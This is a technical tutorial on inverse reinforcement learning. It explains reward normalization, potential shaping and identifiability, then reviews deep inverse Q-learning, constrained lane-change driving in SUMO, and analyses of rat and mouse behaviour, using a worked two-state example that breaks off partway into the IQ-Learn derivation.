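Sometimes no single action has an obvious reward, or the actions are continuous and the expert never takes exactly the same one twice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes the anchor to a reference policy $\mu(a\mid s)$, and fixes the average reward under that policy in each state:

$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

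If $\mu$ always takes the same action in a given state, this is the anchor again. If $\mu$ is uniform and $g=0$, the rewards in each state sum to zero. Averaging the expression for the reward over $\mu$ gives another linear equation,

$$V(s)=g(s)-\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

and the contraction argument carries over word for word. (Estimators built on these equations are a separate matter.) Real measurements can sometimes supply $g$. If a second dataset records the outcomes of patients whose doctors have the same policy and the same reward, the average outcome in each state is a natural value of $g$, with the doctors' own policy as $\mu$.

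Now apply the zero-average version to the two-state example. In state 2, $V(2)=\tfrac12(\ln4+\ln\tfrac43)=0.8370$, and the rewards are $-0.549$ for Left and $+0.549$ for Right. In state 1, half of the reference policy's choices lead to state 2, so

$$V(1)=\tfrac12\big(\ln3+\ln\tfrac32\big)+0.5\times\tfrac12\times0.8370=0.9613.$$

The reward for Left in state 1 is then $\ln\tfrac13+0.9613=-0.137$, and the reward for Right is $\ln\tfrac23+0.9613-0.5\times0.8370=+0.137$. The exact values are $-\tfrac18\ln3$ and $+\tfrac18\ln3$. The true expert receives zero reward for either action.

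We can check that the difference is a shaping term by subtracting the true soft values from the new ones, which gives $\Phi(1)=0.9613-\ln3=-0.137$ and $\Phi(2)=0.8370-\ln4=-0.549$. In state 1, the shaping term is $\Phi(1)=-0.137$ for Left and $\Phi(1)-0.5\,\Phi(2)=-0.137+0.275=+0.137$ for Right, which are the two rewards we just found. In state 2, it lowers the reward of both actions by $0.549$.

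The route totals show the cancellation. There are three routes from state 1: Left, Right then Left, and Right then Right. Their discounted totals are 0, 0 and 0.549 under the true reward, and $-0.137$, $-0.137$ and $0.412$ under the zero-average reward. Each total is lower by the same 0.137 under the zero-average reward.

The error in state 1 comes from state 2, since the zero-average assumption is correct in state 1. The true rewards in state 2 average 0.549, so forcing them to average zero makes state 2 seem less valuable than it is. Because the expert still goes Right from state 1 to state 2 two times out of three, matching its behavior requires overestimating the reward for going Right.

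### Rewards that depend on the state alone

Machine learning researchers have often assumed instead that the reward depends only on where the agent is, so that $r(s,a)=f(s)$. This is a stronger kind of assumption. An anchor or an average can accommodate any policy that gives every action some probability, but a state-only reward can't. If immediate rewards are equal for all actions, any preference between actions must come from where they lead. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can explain the expert exactly when some function $v$ satisfies, for every state and every pair of actions,

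$$\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s)=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[v(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,b)}[v(s')]\Big).$$

The data can therefore refute the assumption, as they do in the two-state example. Both actions in state 2 end the episode, so the right-hand side is zero, but the expert prefers Right by three to one.

Even when the assumption holds, it may not identify the reward. A shaping term turns one state-only reward into another if the expected next potential is the same for every action. For example, a robot on a chessboard that has to move to a neighboring square at every step alternates between black and white squares whatever it does. Adding 1 to the reward of each black square and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from each white one doesn't change the robot's behavior, because the changes cancel in pairs after discounting. They would no longer always cancel if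 the robot could also stand still.

Cao and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if some single state can lead to either in one step. On the chessboard, no chain connects a black square to a white one, so the reward is not identified up to a constant. They prove the same result for random transitions, provided that the actions in each state give as many linearly independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states.

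Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's. It relies on a reward that depends only on the state to separate that reward from the shaping. Kang finds that this separation also requires deterministic transitions, a connected environment and training that reaches its exact optimum.

### Is it only a convention?

One could object that none of this matters much. Kang stresses that the anchor is only a normalization, since it doesn't limit which policies the model can fit. On this view, the choice among rewards that predict identical behavior is a convention, like the choice of zero on a temperature scale.

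The objection holds when the reward is used only to explain behavior in the original environment. It also holds for some predictions about changes to that environment. If a planner adds a bonus of known size to an action, or removes an action without altering what the other actions lead to, the shaping term still cancels, so every normalization predicts the same response. Kalouptsidi and coauthors prove both results in general.

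Unlike the zero of a thermometer scale, $\Phi$ can differ from state to state, so a difference between the rewards of two states can reflect the convention as well as the preferences. In the example, Left's true reward is zero in both states, but the zero-average convention gives it a negative reward four times as large in state 2 as in state 1.

New dynamics cause a different problem. The recovered reward contains the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\Phi(s')]$, an average over the *old* next states. Under new transition probabilities $P'$, the recovered reward equals

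$$\underbrace{r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\Phi(s')]}_{\text{harmless shaping under }P'}\;+\;\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\Phi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[\Phi(s')]\big).$$

The last part doesn't cancel, and a planner would treat it as a real reward. Suppose again that Right in state 1 now reaches state 2 only half the time and otherwise ends the episode. The table gives the recovered rewards in the original environment and the probability of choosing Right in state 1 that each predicts after the change.

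| Normalization | 1, Left | 1, Right | 2, Left | 2, Right | Predicted chance of Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left is zero (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 59% |
| Average is zero | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.55 | 0.55 | 62% |
| Right is zero | −0.55 | 0 | −1.10 | 0 | 65% |
| Soft value is zero ($\log\pi$) | −1.10 | −0.41 | −1.39 | −0.29 | 67% |

All four rewards predict 67% in the original environment. With $\log\pi$ as the reward, the expert wouldn't react to the change at all.

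These errors are small, but economists have found cases where the normalization decides the sign of an answer. Kalouptsidi and coauthors simulate a firm that can enter or leave a market. Data on the scrap value a firm recovers when it leaves are rare, so researchers often set it to zero. This makes entry look less attractive than it is, so the estimated entry costs must be too low, or even negative, to explain why firms enter. A subsidy that cuts entry costs by a percentage would shrink a negative cost toward zero and make entry less attractive, so the predicted effect can have the wrong sign. Kalouptsidi and coauthors find a similar reversal in data on American farmland, where two models that fit the observed choices predict opposite responses to a higher cost of replanting crops, which resembles a fertilizer tax. There, they used land prices as a separate measure of the value function and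 rejected the original normalization.

### Getting more than one reward's worth of evidence

Without such outside data, one option is to report a range of effects. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) drops the zero-payoff assumptions, keeps mild ones (such as that entry costs are positive), and computes the largest and smallest effect consistent with the data. It applies this method to an earlier study of export subsidies, which had found that subsidizing export revenue gives the best return and subsidizing entry costs the worst. That ranking holds under weaker assumptions, but only if scrap values don't vary between states. If they do, entry subsidies could give the best return.

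Another option is to watch the same expert in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of transition probabilities, or two discount factors, identify the reward up to a constant if they differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if non-constant potentials, one for each environment, can turn the true reward into the same wrong reward.

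In the two-state example, the log-odds of Right in state 1 equal the gap between the two immediate rewards plus $0.5\,p\,V(2)$, where $p$ is the chance that Right reaches state 2. The log-odds are 0.693 when $p=1$ and 0.347 when $p=\tfrac12$. The difference, 0.347, must equal $0.25\,V(2)$, so $V(2)=1.39=\ln4$, which is correct. It follows that the two immediate rewards in state 1 are equal, and the rewards in state 2 can also be recovered. The common level of the rewards in state 1 remains unknown because no action in either environment leads to state 1, so the value of that state never influences a choice.

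The environments also have to differ enough. If $p$ fell only to 0.95, the difference in log-odds would be $0.025\,V(2)$, and an error of 0.01 in measuring it would produce an error of 0.4 in $V(2)$. A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment, because an expert whose rewards stay the same acts differently as time runs out. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards can be identified up to a constant in that setting too, given a known final reward and enough variety in where the actions lead.

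## Deep inverse Q-learning, with and without constraints

An analyst can also normalize a reward without noticing. Kalweit and colleagues' family of algorithms requires neither an anchor action nor a known average. It computes the rewards by solving a small linear system in each state. That system has infinitely many solutions, so the reward depends on which one the solver returns.

Deep inverse Q-learning assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with respect to ordinary action-values, which use a hard maximum over the next actions instead of the soft value.

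### One linear system per state

The simplest algorithm in the family is inverse action-value iteration. It takes the transition probabilities and the expert's action probabilities as known. Taking logs of the softmax gives, for any two actions in a state,

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s).$$

Each Q-value is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Call that second part $M(s,a)$, and let

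$$\eta(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-M(s,a),\qquad M(s,a)=\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Substituting $Q^*=r+M$ into the difference of Q-values gives $r(s,a)-r(s,b)=\eta(s,a)-\eta(s,b)$. With $n$ actions, averaging over the $n-1$ alternatives to $a$ gives the central equation of the method:

$$r(s,a)=\eta(s,a)+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\big[r(s,b)-\eta(s,b)\big].$$

There is one such equation per action, so each state has $n$ equations for $n$ unknown rewards. With the unknowns on the left, the coefficient matrix $X$ has ones on the diagonal and $-1/(n-1)$ everywhere else. Multiplying a vector by $X$ subtracts from each entry the average of the others. The right-hand side is the same operation applied to $\eta$, so the whole system is

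$$X(r-\eta)=0.$$

$X$ sends a vector to zero exactly when every entry equals the average of the others. Since no entry exceeds the largest one, the largest can equal the average of the others only if all entries are equal. The vectors that $X$ sends to zero are therefore exactly the constant ones. They form a one-dimensional space, so $X$ has rank $n-1$, and the solutions are $r(s,a)=\eta(s,a)+c(s)$ for any number $c(s)$.

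Kalweit and colleagues prove the rank by row reduction, conclude that a solution always exists, and suggest finding it by least squares. When many solutions fit exactly, a standard least-squares routine returns the one with the smallest sum of squares, which here is

$$r(s,a)=\eta(s,a)-\frac1n\sum_b\eta(s,b).$$

The rewards in each state then sum to zero. This is the zero-average normalization with a uniform reference policy, even though the user did not choose it.

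Computing $M$ requires the Q-values of the next states. If every episode ends and no state can recur within an episode, the algorithm starts with the states whose actions end the episode, where $M=0$, and works backwards, solving one system per state. Otherwise it sweeps over all states repeatedly.

A conference reviewer of Kalweit and colleagues asked whether these sweeps converge. The published version appeals to the convergence of value iteration, which is a little quick, because value iteration keeps the reward fixed and here the reward changes with each sweep. For the minimum-norm solution there is a direct argument. Adding $M$ back to the reward gives the new Q-values:

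$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\frac1n\sum_b\log\pi(b\mid s)+\frac1n\sum_b M(s,b).$$

Only the last term depends on the old Q-values, so the contraction argument for the soft Bellman equation also applies here, and the sweeps converge.

The last two terms of the formula are the same for every action in a state, so the differences between the new Q-values equal the expert's log-probability ratios from the first sweep onward, whatever $M$ is. The softmax of $Q$ therefore reproduces the expert's policy exactly, even if the transition model is wrong. The transition model and the later sweeps affect only the rewards and the overall level of $Q$ in each state.

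### Is it the true reward?

Kalweit and colleagues state that their method recovers the true reward in closed form if the expert follows the assumed softmax. By the rank argument, this can be true only if the true rewards sum to zero over the actions in every state.

The two-state example, used here as a test, has a discount factor of 0.5 and only one non-zero reward, $\ln 3$ for going Right in state 2. Suppose the demonstrator behaves exactly as Kalweit and colleagues assume. The best action in state 2 is worth $\ln 3$, so in state 1 Right is worth $0.5\ln 3$ and Left is worth nothing. The demonstrator therefore goes Right 63% of the time in state 1 and 75% in state 2. Given these probabilities, the algorithm returns rewards of $-0.549$ for Left and $+0.549$ for Right in state 2. It then returns $-0.137$ and $+0.137$ in state 1, where both true rewards are zero. More data would not correct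 these errors, because the probabilities were already exact.

If the expert fits the model, the method recovers the true reward only up to potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves this in general for this kind of expert, showing that the softmax of the ordinary optimal Q-function leaves the same ambiguity as the soft policy.

The published paper adds a theorem that, for any expert who gives every action some probability, the softmax of the fitted Q-function equals the expert's policy. Kalweit and colleagues conclude that their assumption restricts the Q-functions and not the experts. This is mathematically correct, but it also means that no test on the demonstrations can show that an expert violates the assumption. The method perfectly fits even an expert who acts out of habit or by tossing a weighted coin, and it still produces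 a reward function.

The method uses the log of the expert's action probabilities, and the log is undefined when the expert never takes an action. Kalweit and colleagues therefore add a small number $\varepsilon$ to zero probabilities. They say that this changes the match with the expert's policy only slightly, but the choice of $\varepsilon$ has a large effect on the reward. For an expert who always turns left at a junction with two exits, the two action-values differ by 6.9 if $\varepsilon=0.001$ and by 13.8 if $\varepsilon=0.000001$, so the analyst's choice of $\varepsilon$ determines how strongly the expert appears to prefer left.

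### A softmax now, a maximum later

The model assumes that the expert randomizes at the current step but values the future as if it will make the best choice at every later step. Kalweit and colleagues describe this as an approximation that maximizes entropy only locally, at each step.

If the demonstrator instead has soft values, the mismatch adds a specific error to the reward. For a soft expert, $Q(s',a')=V(s')+\log\pi(a'\mid s')$, so the largest Q-value in the next state falls short of the soft value by $-\log\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')$. When next states are deterministic, or the maximum is taken separately in each one, subtracting the hard maximum in place of the soft value adds this term to the reward:

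$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[-\log\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\Big].$$

The term is zero if the expert always takes the same action in the next state, and reaches $\gamma\log n$ if the expert chooses uniformly at random there. The recovered reward therefore implies that the expert prefers states where its behavior is erratic.

In the two-state example, the soft expert goes Right 67% of the time in state 1 and 75% in state 2. The rewards in state 2 come out as before, since nothing follows them. For state 1, the algorithm computes

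$$\eta(1,\text{Left})=\ln\tfrac13=-1.099,\qquad \eta(1,\text{Right})=\ln\tfrac23-0.5\times0.549=-0.680,$$

and subtracting their mean gives rewards of $-0.209$ and $+0.209$.

| | 1, Left | 1, Right | 2, Left | 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.099 |
| Recovered from the expert the method assumes | −0.137 | 0.137 | −0.549 | 0.549 |
| Recovered from a soft expert | −0.209 | 0.209 | −0.549 | 0.549 |

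Of the 0.209, the zero-average normalization accounts for 0.137 and the hard maximum for the other 0.072. The hard maximum introduces an extra term of $0.5\ln\tfrac43=0.144$ for going Right, and forcing the rewards to sum to zero splits it evenly between the two actions. Unlike the error from normalization, the error from the hard maximum isn't potential shaping, so it can change which policy looks best.

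The published equations also treat random next states oddly, taking the maximum outside the expectation, as in the definition of $M$ above. Read literally, this gives the value for an agent that must choose its next action before seeing which state it reaches. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states, and only the left door gives a reward of 1 in the first state and only the right door does in the second. The expected reward is 1 for an agent that sees the state before choosing a door, but 0.5 for one that must choose beforehand. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, puts the maximum inside the expectation, which is correct for an ordinary decision process. The two forms agree when transitions are deterministic.

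### Learning from samples

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the analyst has only a record of triples $(s,a,s')$. Inverse Q-learning, the sampled version of the method, estimates the expert's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as the number of times the expert took $a$ in $s$, divided by the number of visits to $s$.

The next-state values are harder to get because the equation for one action's reward involves $\eta$ for all the alternatives, and so their next-state values too, but a recorded triple shows only where the chosen action led. A second table, the shifted Q-function, solves this by storing an estimate of $M(s,a)$, the Q-value minus the immediate reward. Each recorded triple moves the entry for its own state and action toward $\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ and leaves the other entries unchanged. Because these updates take the maximum in each recorded next state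 and then average, this version estimates the ordinary form, with the maximum inside the expectation.

For each triple, the algorithm updates the shifted Q-function, computes $\eta$ for every action in $s$, moves $r(s,a)$ part of the way toward the right-hand side of the central equation, and then moves $Q(s,a)$ toward $r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Once the tables converge, the reward equals the Q-function minus the shifted Q-function, which is the inverse Bellman equation with a hard maximum.

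Without the least-squares solver, the rewards needn't sum to zero. In state 2 of the example, suppose both rewards start at zero and the learning rate is small. Each triple changes only the reward of the action the expert took, and the expert goes Right three times as often as Left. The reward for Right therefore moves about three times as far, and the rewards settle near $-0.275$ for Left and $+0.824$ for Right. The gap is still $\ln3$, but the level depends on the starting point and the order of the updates, so the two versions of the algorithm return different rewards from the same demonstrations.

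Deep inverse Q-learning replaces the tables with neural networks so that it can handle continuous states. One network each represents the reward, the Q-function and the shifted Q-function, and a classifier predicts the expert's action probabilities. The version for a fixed dataset repeats the following loop:

1. Draw a small batch of recorded triples.
2. Move the shifted Q-function toward $\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$.
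3. Train the classifier on the recorded actions, then compute $\eta$ for every action from its log-probabilities and the shifted Q-function.
4. Move the reward of the recorded action toward the right-hand side of the central equation.
5. Move the Q-function toward $r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$.

The reward, the Q-function and the shifted Q-function appear in one another's targets, so errors could compound. To reduce this risk, Kalweit and colleagues compute the targets from target networks, which are copies that move one ten-thousandth of the way toward the trained networks at each step. They also clip the log-probabilities and skip updates for actions whose predicted probability is below a small threshold. An implementation should use the ordinary cross-entropy loss in step 3, because the printed formula leaves the chosen action out of its normalizing sum, and with two actions such a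 loss generally has no minimum.

With continuous states, the dataset rarely contains the same state twice, so each state usually comes with one recorded action, and the shifted Q-values of all the other actions are extrapolated from similar states. The loss in step 4 also doesn't determine the level of the reward. It stays the same if the reward network and its target copy both shift by the same amount for every action in a state, so training runs that start from different random weights can end with different rewards but the same policy.

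### Objectworld

Kalweit and colleagues first tested the family on Objectworld, a standard benchmark for inverse reinforcement learning. Their version is a 32 by 32 grid with 50 colored objects. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. A cell has a positive reward if it is near objects of both of two particular colors, a negative reward if it is near only the first color, and zero reward otherwise.

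The measure of success is the expected value difference, which is the value of the expert's policy minus the value of the policy derived from the learned reward, both calculated under the true reward. Zero is a perfect score. The main test used 1.7 million transitions from an expert that follows the softmax policy the method assumes.

| Method | Expected value difference | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|
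| Inverse action-value iteration | 0.09 | 1.77 minutes |
| Inverse Q-learning (sampled) | 1.47 | 21.06 minutes |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 11.58 | 8.08 hours |
| The same, with one planning step per reward update | 4.33 | 12.2 hours |

Inverse action-value iteration was about 270 times as fast as the full maximum-entropy method, and the sampled version was about 23 times as fast. Cutting the maximum-entropy method's inner loop to a single step made each round much faster, but the method then needed so many more rounds that the total time increased.

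Some of the maximum-entropy baseline's error in the accuracy comparison comes from the form of its reward, which is linear in the features of a cell. The true reward isn't linear, because a cell near the first color is good or bad depending on whether the second color is also close. The expert also chose actions according to the model that the new method assumes, which a reviewer called potentially unfair. The published version adds a test with an expert who always takes the best action, in which both new methods scored 0.22 and the full maximum-entropy method scored 2.8.

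The larger problem is that a good score is weak evidence that the recovered reward is correct. A dataset of 1.7 million transitions contains about 1,660 for each cell on average, so counting the expert's actions would give an excellent policy, and inverse action-value iteration reproduces the supplied action probabilities by construction. But the reward it recovers can't be the true one. In Objectworld the true reward depends only on the cell, so all five actions in a cell have the same reward. The minimum-norm rewards in a cell sum to zero, which is wrong for every cell whose true reward isn't zero. The method can still get an expected value difference of 0.09 with the wrong reward, because the measure compares policies and potential shaping doesn't change policies.

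The ranking reversed on small datasets when Kalweit and colleagues also trained on 8 to 512 demonstrations of eight steps each. Eight demonstrations give only 64 recorded moves for 1,024 cells, so a table has no data for most of the grid. A deep version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from features that all the cells share, did better than the new methods with up to 256 demonstrations. At 512, its error rose sharply and varied a lot between runs, and the new methods did better. The deep version of inverse Q-learning was given the action distribution in these tests instead of having to learn it, so they don't show how well its classifier generalizes.

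The reviewer also suggested counting the expert's actions before training instead of updating the counts during it. This changed the expected value difference only from 1.47 to 1.42, well within the variation between runs.

### Adding rules that the demonstrator ignored

A recovered reward can also help a learner obey a rule that the expert didn't follow. Constrained inverse Q-learning handles rules that forbid particular actions in particular states. Each rule has a cost function and a threshold. An action is safe in a state if its cost there is within the threshold for every rule.

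An agent that is trained without safety constraints and then picks the best safe action at each step can miss the best safe route. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) show this in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* with a small decision tree. The agent first chooses between two roads. One leads to a fork, where an unsafe branch gives a reward of 3 and a safe branch gives 1. The other is safe all the way and gives 2. Ordinary Q-learning assigns the first road a value of 3, so the agent takes it. At the fork, the safety check rules out the unsafe branch, and the agent gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got on the other road.

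The agent has to know about the rule before it reaches the fork. So the method trains a second Q-function, $Q^C$, which takes its maximum over the safe actions $S(s')$ only:

$$Q^C(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q^C(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in S(s')}Q^C(s',a')\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the tree, the value of the first road drops to 1, so the agent takes the second. The unconstrained Q-function is still used to infer the reward, because the demonstrator did not know about the rule, but the agent chooses its actions using $Q^C$.

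A hard limit on the actions avoids having to choose the size of a penalty for breaking the rule. A penalty added to the reward would have to outweigh anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule, so its size would depend on the scale of the recovered reward, which partly reflects how consistent the expert was.

Kalweit and colleagues tested the deep version of the constrained method on lane changes in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The simulated road was a three-lane highway, 1,000 meters long, with 30 to 90 vehicles. The agent could keep its lane, move left or move right, while separate controllers handled acceleration and collision avoidance. The demonstrator was a program trained with a reward for driving smoothly and close to 20 meters per second. The demonstrator had no rule about lanes, but the new driver had to follow a version of the German rule that drivers must move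 right when there is a gap of at least 20 seconds.

After training on 50,000 recorded transitions, the constrained driver broke no rules in any test scenario across five training runs and was only slightly slower than the demonstrator. It drove competently even after training on just 1,000 transitions, roughly half an hour of driving.

The zero violations are the less informative result, because the driver chooses only among actions that pass the safety check and so can't break a rule the check covers, however poor its reward. It had to learn to drive fast within the rules. It's hard to tell how much of that speed is due to the recovered reward, because the comparison left out an obvious baseline, a behavioral clone that picks its most probable safe action. By the same reasoning as in the fork example, such a clone should do worse where obeying the rule takes planning, but how often that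 happens on a three-lane highway would have to be measured.

In the same experiment, Kalweit and colleagues also trained a constrained driver on the *true* reward, with the same number of transitions and iterations, and it did much worse than the one trained on the recovered reward. They present this as a strength of the recovered reward, which they think incorporates long-term information. This is plausible, because shaping can move the value of later events into the immediate reward, as when Right in state 1 of the example earns 0.137 for a prize that comes a step later. An agent can learn from such a reward without looking as far ahead. But if the recovered reward had been the true one, the two drivers should have learned about equally fast, so the faster learning is evidence that the method returns some other reward.

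### Does the ambiguity spoil the reuse?

If a rule only removes actions, the ambiguity in the reward should not affect which of the remaining policies is best, because the shaping term still cancels when the agent compares policies that obey the rule. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note the same invariance for constraints on a policy's average costs, as long as the transition probabilities don't change.

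We can check this in the two-state example by forbidding Right in state 2. Under the true reward, every remaining route from state 1 is worth zero, so a constrained agent has no reason to prefer either action. The two actions are also equal under the reward recovered from the expert that the method assumes. Left is worth $-0.137$, and Right is worth $0.137-0.5\times0.549$, which is also $-0.137$.

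With the reward recovered from the soft expert, Left is worth $-0.209$ and Right $-0.065$, so the agent now always goes Right without good reason. The gap of 0.144 is the extra term from the hard maximum. In this example, the error comes from the mistaken model of the expert, and the normalization is harmless.

The lane-change test not only removes actions but also changes the transition probabilities, because all vehicles keep right in the new scenario and the other vehicles are part of the agent's environment. A shaped reward can then favor the wrong policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a recovered reward carries over to every small change in the dynamics, under any constraint thresholds, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. The agent drove well in SUMO, which suggests that the effect was small there, although no theorem guaranteed this.

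The demonstrations may also include few of the situations that a constrained driver meets. A driver who keeps right spends more time in the right-hand lane, perhaps behind slow trucks, than a demonstrator who was free to pass and stay left. The constrained update does not correct any errors in the reward network's output for those situations.

Reuse in the opposite direction, from a demonstrator who obeyed a rule to an agent who need not, requires even more caution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. An unconstrained expert with an entropy bonus would take the better action 88% of the time, but a safety rule caps it at 75%, so the expert takes it 75% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know about the rule infers a reward gap of $\ln3$, or about 1.1, instead of 2, and would still predict 75% after the rule is lifted. In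 general, whenever a rule of this kind is binding, the demonstrations no longer identify the reward even up to shaping. An analyst who learned from German drivers and ignored the keep-right rule could likewise mistake obedience for a preference for the right-hand lane.

### Rats, mice and uncertain rewards

Neuroscientists have been among the main users of these algorithms. In *NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2022), rats held down a lever for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration, and got sugar water if they let go within the next 0.6 seconds. The model divides time into steps of 0.2 seconds, and at each step the rat can hold on or let go. Time only runs forward, so inverse action-value iteration needs a single backward pass. The learned policy matched each rat's distribution of release times exactly, as it must by construction.

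The researchers then trained a network to predict the inferred reward from the firing of about 30 neurons, and solved for the policy to predict when the rat would let go on trials the network hadn't seen. This method predicted the exact time step in 36% of trials for one rat and 44% for the other, compared with 21% and 34% for a network that predicted the action directly from the same signals. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only two rats and accuracy varied by around 10 percentage points between splits of the data. Still, the result shows that a recovered reward can be useful even if it isn't the true one, in this case as a training target that takes later steps into account.

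An animal may also switch intentions partway through a task. Zhu and colleagues model this with one reward function per intention and a Markov chain that switches between them. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses the current rewards to compute the probability that each intention was active at each moment. It then uses these probabilities to draw a subset of the demonstrations for each intention, and runs inverse action-value iteration, or its sampled version, on each subset.

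They applied it to mice that roamed a dark labyrinth with 127 positions, one of which had water. For thirsty mice, a model with two intentions scored best on a standard criterion that weighs fit against the number of parameters. The mice went straight to the water under one intention, and returned to the entrance and stayed there under the other. The first dominated early in a trial and gradually gave way to the second. The model predicted the animals' moves on held-out trajectories better than a model in which the rewards drift smoothly over time.

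In another experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts, and the one that gave water changed from time to time. The researchers didn't have a model of this environment, so they used the sampled version, with the outcomes and choices of the last three trials as the state. They settled on three intentions. The mice chose correctly in 86% of trials under the one Zhu and colleagues call exploitation, and in 64% and 56% under the other two.

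Zhu and colleagues describe the rewards as interpretable, but they base their labels mostly on policies: where the mice go, how often they switch spouts, and how long each pattern lasts. This is much safer than comparing the recovered reward at the water port with the one at the entrance, because the level of the reward in each state is still set by convention.

Another way to handle the ambiguity is to report a distribution of rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same expert, who follows a softmax of ordinary Q-values, but starts from a prior distribution over rewards. A neural network gives a mean and a spread for each Q-value, and a second output describes how the Q-values vary together. These correlations matter because the demonstrations can't distinguish a set of Q-values from the same set shifted by a constant,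 so the Q-values must share the uncertainty about their common level.

The inverse Bellman equation then turns the distribution of Q-values into a distribution of rewards, without solving the decision process again for each candidate reward. The hard maximum of several normally distributed values isn't normally distributed, so Bajgar and colleagues approximate it by taking the maximum of two values at a time and treating each result as normal. They tested the method on tasks ranging from small grids to two Atari games, where it learned from raw pixels.

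The prior now favors some rewards over others that explain the behavior equally well, as the least-squares solver did in inverse action-value iteration. But the analyst has to state the prior explicitly, and the spread of the result gives some idea of how much the demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward.

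## Inverse soft-Q learning without an environment

Deep inverse Q-learning trains four networks, and its hard maximum distorts the recovered reward when the expert's values are soft. Inverse soft-Q learning, or IQ-Learn, uses the soft value throughout and trains only one network when there are finitely many actions. Garg and colleagues derive it by rewriting the maximum-entropy problem so that the Q-function is the only unknown. With a fixed dataset, a further rewriting turns the objective into behavioral cloning plus a penalty on the implicit reward.

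### From a game to one function

The derivation starts from a game between a reward and a policy:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_E[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-H(\pi)-\psi(r)\Big\}.$$

This is the problem that the older loop solves, with $\pi$ as the competing policy, except for the last term, $\psi(r)$. This term is a convex penalty that stops the reward from growing without limit. The main choice for $\psi$ is the mean squared reward on the expert's data, $\psi(r)=\frac{1}{4\alpha}\mathbb{E}_E[r^2]$, where a larger $\alpha$ means a weaker penalty.

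The objective is convex in the competing policy's occupancy measure and concave in the reward, so swapping the maximum and the minimum doesn't change the solution. After the swap, the problem is to find a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, with a bonus for entropy. The penalty on the reward determines how closeness is measured. Penalizing the mean squared reward corresponds to using the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between the two occupancy measures.

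Garg and colleagues replace the reward with a Q-function. For a fixed policy $\pi$, each reward has exactly one Q-function, and the reward can be recovered from it as $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^\pi(s')]$, so searching over all Q-functions covers every reward. Here $V^\pi(s)$ is again the average of $Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over actions drawn from $\pi$.

This substitution also simplifies what the competing policy earns. Its reward and entropy, averaged over its own occupancy measure, add up to

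$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V^\pi(s)-\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Written as a sum over time steps, the right-hand side telescopes, just as shaping terms do along a trajectory:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s_t)-\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big].$$

Only the value of the initial states remains, so the method does not need to simulate where the policy goes. In the two-state example, with every episode starting in state 1, the expert's average reward is 0.137 and its average entropy is 0.412. They add up to 0.549, which is half of $\ln 3$, the soft value of state 1.

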